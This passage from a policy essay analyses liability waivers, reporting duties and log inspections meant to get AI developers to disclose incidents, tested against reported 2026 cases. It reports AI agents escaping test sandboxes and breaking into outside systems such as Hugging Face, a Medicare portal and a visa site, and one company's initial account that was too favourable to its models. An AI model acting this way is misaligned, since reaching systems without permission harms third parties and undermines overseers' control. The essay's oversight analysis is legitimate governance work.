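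However, both would first have to learn about the break-in. The bill doesn't require the developer to tell the victim, and the supplier couldn't get the report through a public-records request. Commerce could warn the supplier if it saw a risk to public safety, but it wouldn't have to. The developer might therefore escape a lawsuit it would have faced if the report had been public.

The sole-purpose rule could cause the same problem hospitals face when they write one analysis for both the state and a patient safety organisation. A developer's engineers need a frank account of what went wrong to fix the sandbox. If the same document went to Commerce, a court might decide that the developer hadn't written it solely for the report. A cautious lawyer would advise writing two documents, and the one for the government would probably be less informative.

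The ban on using reports to regulate may go too far. If one developer reported a sandbox escape every month, Commerce might reasonably want to require that developer to build a better sandbox. The department could argue that it was preventing a risk to public safety, which the bill allows, while the developer could argue that Commerce was using the developer's own reports to regulate it. Courts would have to decide which clause prevails.

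The bill could also lead to too many reports. Agents often try to get around restrictions on websites, and each attempt could count as seeking unauthorised access. Developers would face a heavy daily penalty for omissions and have strong protection for whatever they submitted, so they would have a strong incentive to send Commerce thousands of trivial cases, much as chemical companies could benefit from submitting doubtful studies to the EPA in 1991. The bill requires Commerce to minimise ambiguity and undue burden, so whether this happened would depend on how well Commerce's guidelines separated serious attempts from routine ones.

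### A Texas defence for companies that test their systems

Texas has enacted something closer to self-audit immunity. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI systems for certain purposes, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging suicide. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also has one if it finds the violation in an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework.

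The defence gives companies a reason to test and removes the fear that a test will create liability, but it doesn't require them to tell the state what they find. An AI company could discover a violation, say nothing, and mention the test only if the Attorney General sued. The Texas environmental audit law, by contrast, gives a firm immunity only for violations that it discloses.

The defence probably has little practical effect. Many of the Act's prohibitions depend on the company's intent, which the company usually knows without testing. The Act also wasn't written for agents that break into other organisations' computers, so the defence would have had little bearing on the incidents of 2026.

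### Protection in return for publishing documents

Many state laws and bills now centre on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around this approach in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Some legislators have proposed limiting lawsuits against developers that publish such documents.

The clearest example is SB 3444, a bill under discussion in Illinois in April 2026. It would limit a developer's liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and would lapse if Congress passed an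 overlapping law.

OpenAI supported a state bill to limit liability for catastrophic AI harm. A spokesperson said that the bill focused on the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). OpenAI also warned against inconsistent state rules. Defenders of the bill can add that open-ended liability might slow useful products, and that the bill would give developers a financial reason to publish information they might otherwise keep to themselves.

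However, a developer could be careless without being reckless. Suppose a company publishes a safety report describing its sandbox but never properly checks whether the sandbox works, and an agent escapes and shuts down a power grid. If a court found the company negligent but not reckless, those who suffered losses might recover nothing from it. Dana's worry about forgiveness is particularly serious here, because the company would gain protection before the harm occurred and without having to repair anything.

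The bill would also do little to encourage disclosure. A developer would earn protection by publishing general documents, much as a Texas firm secures its position by filing a notice of audit, and would not have to report any incidents. The limit on liability might make a developer less afraid to admit a disaster, but a disaster on that scale would be hard to hide anyway. The limit wouldn't reduce the legal risk of admitting a break-in at one company, because a break-in is not a critical harm.

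The federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offers a similar exchange. It would protect developers from most lawsuits over their systems' mistakes if they published how their models work. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals would stay responsible for advice they give with AI's help. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness, misconduct or self-driving vehicles. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, Lummis's office argued that the bill was not "blanket immunity", because publication would let professionals make informed choices about which tools to use. Congress had not passed it, or any other federal law on AI, by October 2026.

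The argument is reasonable where a professional can check the result. A lawyer can look up a case a model cites and is better placed than the developer to catch an invented one. The argument is weaker when a doctor relies on a model to read a scan because it can detect things the doctor can't. Even a detailed specification may not reveal that the model fails on a particular kind of patient, and the developer may be the only one with enough data to notice. The protection also seems to have little to do with bystanders such as Hugging Face, which hadn't chosen to use the agents that attacked it.

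In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility" for severe harms. This may be consistent with its support for SB 3444 two months earlier, because that bill's protection was conditional. Khan points out that the blueprint leaves open the important question of whether compliance with published safety rules would be a complete defence or only evidence that the developer took due care. In the power-grid example, the victims would lose under the first approach, but under the second they could still win by showing that the company had never properly checked its sandbox.

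## A self-audit immunity scheme for AI developers, tested on the 2026 incidents

Several researchers have suggested giving AI developers an incentive to report their own incidents, in some cases with environmental regulation in mind.

### Proposals to protect developers that report

AI researchers have known about the EPA's policy since at least 2022, when *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on third-party audits of AI, listed it among existing audit programmes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar arrangement, in which an organisation that finds violations through systematic auditing, discloses them promptly and corrects them can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases.

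That description comes from the paper's glossary. The paper's formal recommendation on safe harbours would protect auditors and researchers who examine a developer's systems in good faith. Brundage and colleagues are wary of shielding the developers themselves, and warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors.

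Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, are more favourable. They suggest protecting developers from liability arising from their reports, and name environmental and financial regulation as models. They worry, as Pfaff and Sanchirico did about environmental audits, that a duty to disclose test results may deter companies from testing rigorously. They would also punish negligent or deliberate misreporting and use independent auditors to help detect it.

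In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that even mandatory reporting systems can have low compliance, as with reports of adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting may work better when combined with safe harbours or other incentives, and they favour mandatory reports from developers alongside voluntary reports from users. SB 53, which California enacted three months later, includes both kinds of reporting but no safe harbour.

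They suggest that a developer could be exempt from the mandatory requirements if it tests its model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This idea looks worse after the incidents of 2026. Many of them happened during tests, so the exemption might have excused the developers with the most to report.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed a voluntary, confidential reporting hub that would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. It would probably be based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards and doesn't punish anyone. NASA plays a similar role in receiving reports from pilots. Contributors could get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. The hub might share incidents with enforcement agencies, but would try to minimise retribution against the organisations that had reported them.

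Safe harbours protect outside researchers, who may break a company's terms of service by testing its model for dangerous behaviour and then lose their account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reported that, in early 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and the other major companies it examined offered no safe harbour. Outsiders also struggle to find the right place to report problems. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems, found that only three allowed anonymous reports, and built a form that can send one report to several recipients. Measures like these make it more likely that someone else will reveal a developer's problem, but they don't protect a developer that reports itself.

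The US government began designing its own process for developers to report incidents in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If so, the government is considering offering limited liability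 in exchange for disclosure, and the value of this to developers will depend on the terms.

### A model scheme

The following scheme is an illustration. It adapts the EPA's conditions to AI agents, and assumes that a law prohibits unauthorised access by a developer's agents and lets an authority fine the developer for it. The authority waives the fine if the developer meets all eight conditions:

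1. The developer systematically searches its agents' logs at least every three months, and again within two weeks of another developer reporting a new kind of incident. Announcing a search earns nothing.
2. It reports an incident to the authority within 21 days of discovery, and can correct the report in good faith for another 90 days. The clock starts when any employee or contractor has a reasonable basis for believing that an agent reached an outside system without permission.
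3. It keeps its agents' logs for at least a year, and keeps everything related to an incident until the authority closes the case.
4. It reports before a victim, researcher, journalist, whistleblower or government body has made the incident public or told the authority.
5. It tells each victim within 72 hours of identifying them.
6. It stops the activity at once, fixes the cause within 60 days and doesn't resume similar tests until then.
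7. The incident caused no death, serious injury or major damage. The company's staff did not knowingly or recklessly allow it, and the company had not already discovered an incident with the same cause in the past three years.
8. An outside examiner approved by the authority checks the report against the logs and inspects a sample of other runs. The examiner decides which period to cover, and the developer can't edit the findings.

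The third condition matters because a company can't report what it has deleted. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) notes that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep less documentation.

The last condition is meant to address weaknesses in the FAA's disclosure programme, whose inspectors often couldn't show that an airline had fixed the problem it had disclosed. Brundage and colleagues also warn of Boeing's example. The FAA let the company certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests reported "undue pressure" from management.

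### How the 2026 incidents would have fared

Since this authority did not exist, the table treats a developer's public statement or its notice to a government victim as its report.

| Incident | Did the developer come forward first? | Did it report within 21 days? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | Yes, counting from 20 July | No immunity |
| Anthropic's three break-ins found in July | Yes | Yes | Immunity, if an examiner confirms the report |
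| Anthropic's January break-in | Yes | Only if staff found it on or after 19 August | Depends on the date |
| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | Apparently | Only if staff found it on or after 20 August | Depends on the date |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | No | Unclear | No immunity |
| Anthropic's visa applications | Apparently | Depends on when staff found them | Depends on the date |
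| Google's incidents | Depends on who noticed first | Depends on when staff found them | Depends on the facts |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI fails the fourth condition. This may seem harsh, because Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI identified them. A regulator could reduce the fine, say by half, for a developer that identifies itself before anyone else identifies it. Developers would then still have a reason to come forward after a victim has noticed an attack by unknown agents.

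The reporting deadline would have mattered more for the earlier warnings. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. The scheme would have required OpenAI to report that escape by about 16 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI would also have had trouble meeting the sixth condition, because it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July and agents were back on the internet a day later.

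The investigations would not have satisfied the eighth condition either. OpenAI limited METR's and Redwood Research's review to one week in July and could redact their report. OpenAI also notified EU authorities of the incident, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

#### Anthropic

The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July most clearly meet the scheme's conditions. The company reported them within days, before anyone else made them public. Its search fits the first condition because another developer's report prompted it.

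Anthropic's first account was incomplete and too favorable to its models, but the scheme would allow good-faith corrections. Its later conclusion that the models had been reckless wouldn't cost the company its immunity, because the seventh condition covers only recklessness by staff. If that condition covered reckless models too, it would exclude many of the incidents that the authority most needs to hear about. An examiner would still have to check whether staff should have noticed the open internet connection sooner.

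The January break-in is harder to judge. Anthropic found it in August and disclosed it on 9 September. If staff found it on 25 August, the company met the deadline with six days to spare, but if they found it on 5 August, the company was two weeks late. The scheme therefore needs a reliable record of when people opened the relevant logs and what they wrote to each other about them.

The same problem arises with the visa applications, which the model filed in May and August. If staff knew about the first ones in May, Anthropic failed to fix a known fault, but it could still receive immunity if they found them all together in the autumn.

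#### The Medicare portal and Google

OpenAI easily met the deadline if its staff found the Medicare intrusion shortly before reporting it on 10 September. If they understood it on the day it happened, 18 June, the deadline was 9 July, and OpenAI missed it by nine weeks. The company has a strong interest in the later date, so the authority shouldn't accept that date on the company's word alone.

Even if OpenAI qualified for immunity, a US authority couldn't waive penalties under Australian law. Agents cross borders more easily than factory emissions do, so a developer's disclosure could earn it immunity in the US while giving investigators in other countries the evidence they need.

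Google wouldn't earn immunity just by acknowledging similar incidents. The authority would need to know when Google's staff first recognised the behaviour, whether a victim or researcher noticed it earlier, and what Google did next.

These cases suggest that the conditions would reward the right kind of conduct. They can't show that immunity would bring out more incidents, because developers or outsiders revealed all of these without it. The scheme would have rewarded Anthropic for something it did anyway. A better test would use incidents that developers have found and kept quiet about.

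### What immunity would be worth

Suppose the fine for a break-in is at most $1 million, the developer sees a 50% chance that someone will discover the break-in, and reporting costs almost nothing. Immunity removes an expected fine of $500,000. Under the first section's formula, that makes reporting the better choice for the developer only if its collateral and repair costs are below $1 million. This limit falls to about $110,000 if the chance of discovery is 10%, and rises to $9 million if it is 90%.

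A $1 million limit is low for a large developer. If the developer would fix its sandbox anyway, the repair cost doesn't affect the comparison, but lawsuits, lost customers and months of reviewing logs could still cost more than $1 million.

Immunity is worth nothing to a developer that faces no penalty, and most developers in the United States don't face even a $1 million fine. No general federal duty covers incidents like these, and California's duty didn't cover even the Hugging Face attack.

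Different authorities enforce the existing laws that might still apply. Besides the FTC's powers over misleading safety claims, CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* mentions that the Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly allowed its agents to commit a crime, and that all 50 states have laws on exposed personal data. A waiver from the Department of Commerce alone would not protect a developer from any of these, so the developer's lawyers would want the other agencies to sign the same agreement.

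#### Why developers disclosed anyway

The formula leaves out the extra damage to a developer if an incident it concealed comes out later. That risk may lead it to disclose even without a fine. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the developer should disclose when getting caught would hurt it more than twice as much as coming forward; if the chance is 10%, more than ten times as much.

That may be realistic for a company whose customers and investors care about safety. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October, so it had reason to avoid a later revelation that it had hidden break-ins. Employees may also have leaked the story or believed that victims should know. We can't tell how much each reason mattered.

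Developers also depend on the government's goodwill. CNA reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Another suspension could cost far more than a $1 million fine, which gives a developer a reason to be frank with officials but also a reason to hide anything that might alarm them. Immunity from fines wouldn't remove the fear of suspension. The government could promise to lift any suspension once an examiner confirms the repair. This would be more sensible than promising not to suspend a model because of a self-reported incident, which would leave the government unable to stop a model that was still attacking hospitals.

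### A duty to report, with reduced penalties for the incident

The most direct way to make the immunity bargain work is to penalize silence. Suppose the law sets a $1 million fine for a break-in and a further $5 million fine for failing to report it. A developer that reports pays only a quarter of the first fine. It also bears $3 million in collateral costs if the break-in becomes known, and an unreported break-in has a 50% chance of being discovered. Reporting then costs $3.25 million and silence costs an average of $4.5 million, so the developer reports. Without the fine for silence, even a full waiver of the first fine would not be enough, because reporting would cost $3 million and silence an average of $2 million.

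The remaining quarter of the fine also gives the developer a reason to build a better sandbox, which partly answers Dana's worry about forgiveness. The law would also have to require the log searches in the first condition and penalise companies that skipped them, so that companies couldn't avoid the duty by not looking.

Some evidence suggests that reporting duties change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Kesari also found a loophole in states that exempted encrypted data, where companies didn't report breaches even if thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A vague phrase such as "loss of control" could similarly let AI developers avoid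 reporting.

The Justice Department's experience suggests that a discount alone may attract few companies, even for serious misconduct. Since 2016 it has offered to drop criminal cases against companies that disclose misconduct, cooperate and put things right. The policy first covered foreign bribery. In 2023 the department extended it to all corporate misconduct and offered to cut fines by 50% to 75%. Bloomberg Law's *Why Don't More Companies Disclose Bad Behavior to DOJ?* (2023) counted only 19 companies that had avoided prosecution this way by the end of 2023, compared with more than 60 criminal enforcement actions against companies. Three of the 19 did so in 2023, despite the wider policy.

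The companies had to give up their profits from the misconduct, several of them within ten business days, which may have deterred others from disclosing. Large profits didn't disqualify a company, since one that had made $32.7 million still avoided prosecution. The count of 19 leaves out companies that disclosed but didn't qualify, and nobody knows how many found misconduct and said nothing. One success for about every three enforcement actions may be respectable if most companies never discovered their misconduct.

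### Protection from lawsuits as well as fines

If lawsuits make up most of the cost of disclosing, a regulator could encourage more disclosure by limiting lawsuits than by waiving a small fine. Wei and Heim report that individuals and companies commonly give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But physicians may not behave as they predicted, and a company has more lawyers and more money at stake.

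The obvious objection is that giving the developer immunity would leave victims to bear their own losses. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and it would be unfair to deny it compensation because OpenAI had made its disclosure on time. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar gap, in which neither the developer nor its auditor would be liable for harm.

US antitrust law offers a compromise. A member of a price-fixing cartel can owe triple damages for harm caused by the whole group. Since 2004, a company that confesses under the Justice Department's leniency policy and helps the victims with their lawsuits has owed only single damages for its own sales. An AI law could likewise require a developer that reports a safety problem to compensate its victims in full but protect it from punitive damages. It could also keep the report out of court while letting victims obtain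 the original logs.

This would make disclosure cheaper, but perhaps not by enough to change the developer's decision. Suppose $800,000 of the developer's $3 million in collateral costs comes from punitive damages. Removing them leaves $2.2 million, still more than twice the limit with a $1 million fine and a 50% chance of discovery. At the same chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $2.2 million for immunity to make disclosure the cheaper choice.

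### Reports of near misses

OpenAI's warnings in May and June were near misses, and reporting them might have helped prevent the later attack. Near misses are much more common than disasters. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim find a consensus among researchers that organisations shouldn't be punished for near misses they report themselves. Developers also risk less by reporting a near miss than a disaster, since no victim can sue them.

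A regulator that collects both near-miss reports and evidence for fines may struggle to do either well. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. Near-miss reports could therefore go to NIST, while another agency handles fines. NIST could tell that agency if a known fault is still unfixed after 60 days, so that a developer can't report the same escape every month without fixing it.

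Companies might not take part. The US railway regulator copied NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where competition may discourage sharing and almost no unions exist to help run a programme like ASAP. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers that contribute reports should receive other developers' safety information. This would discourage the free-riding that weakened the cyber threat exchange. But urgent warnings should go to everyone, because a developer that refuses to join can still endanger the public.

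A near-miss system could also fill up with trivial reports, as could the one in Moran's bill. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition and revising it as reports come in. Developers could send monthly counts of blocked attempts and write individual reports only when an agent gets past a barrier.

### Random inspections of logs

Unlike the waivers, inspections would raise the chance of discovery. With $3 million in collateral costs, immunity would make disclosure worthwhile only if that chance reached 75% for a $1 million fine, or 23% for a $10 million fine.

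Simple random samples would rarely achieve this. Anthropic's first review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. An inspector who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance. Inspectors would do better to look first at runs with signs of internet access and very difficult tasks. Random sampling would have worked better in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, where 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions. A sample of 20 runs would have included at least one of the 10 about 85% of the time.

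A developer could still hide the relevant logs. Auditors need to know that they have seen everything important, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers and recording how a company uses its computing power, which could reveal test runs with no logs. Kolt and colleagues propose a deposit that developers would get back gradually if they took part in good faith. If logs were missing, the authority could keep the deposit without having to prove what they contained.

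Inspections also carry risks, since logs can contain trade secrets, customers' data and details of unpatched software flaws. Inspectors could work on the developer's premises and take away only their findings. This would be expensive, but a few well-chosen inspections might encourage disclosure more than a larger discount would, because developers wouldn't know which runs inspectors would choose.

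### Immunity only for the first to come forward

The Justice Department's policy on price-fixing cartels gives immunity only to the first company that confesses, so each member risks losing it by waiting. After the department made immunity automatic in 1993 for the first company to report before an investigation, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that the number of cartels uncovered rose soon after the change and then fell below its earlier level. This pattern is consistent with leniency exposing existing cartels and then deterring new ones, although nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

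The comparison with AI developers is imperfect because cartel members know about each other's crimes, whereas OpenAI normally can't see what Anthropic's agents have done. But employees, victims and outside testers may know about an incident. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built its hacking tests, shared the misunderstanding that left Claude connected to the internet. If both could face a fine and only the first to report received immunity, each would have a reason to hurry.

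The rule would have to apply separately to each incident. If only the first developer in the industry could receive immunity, OpenAI's statement of 21 July might have used it up. Anthropic, which began its search two days later, would then have known that it could gain nothing by reporting what it found.
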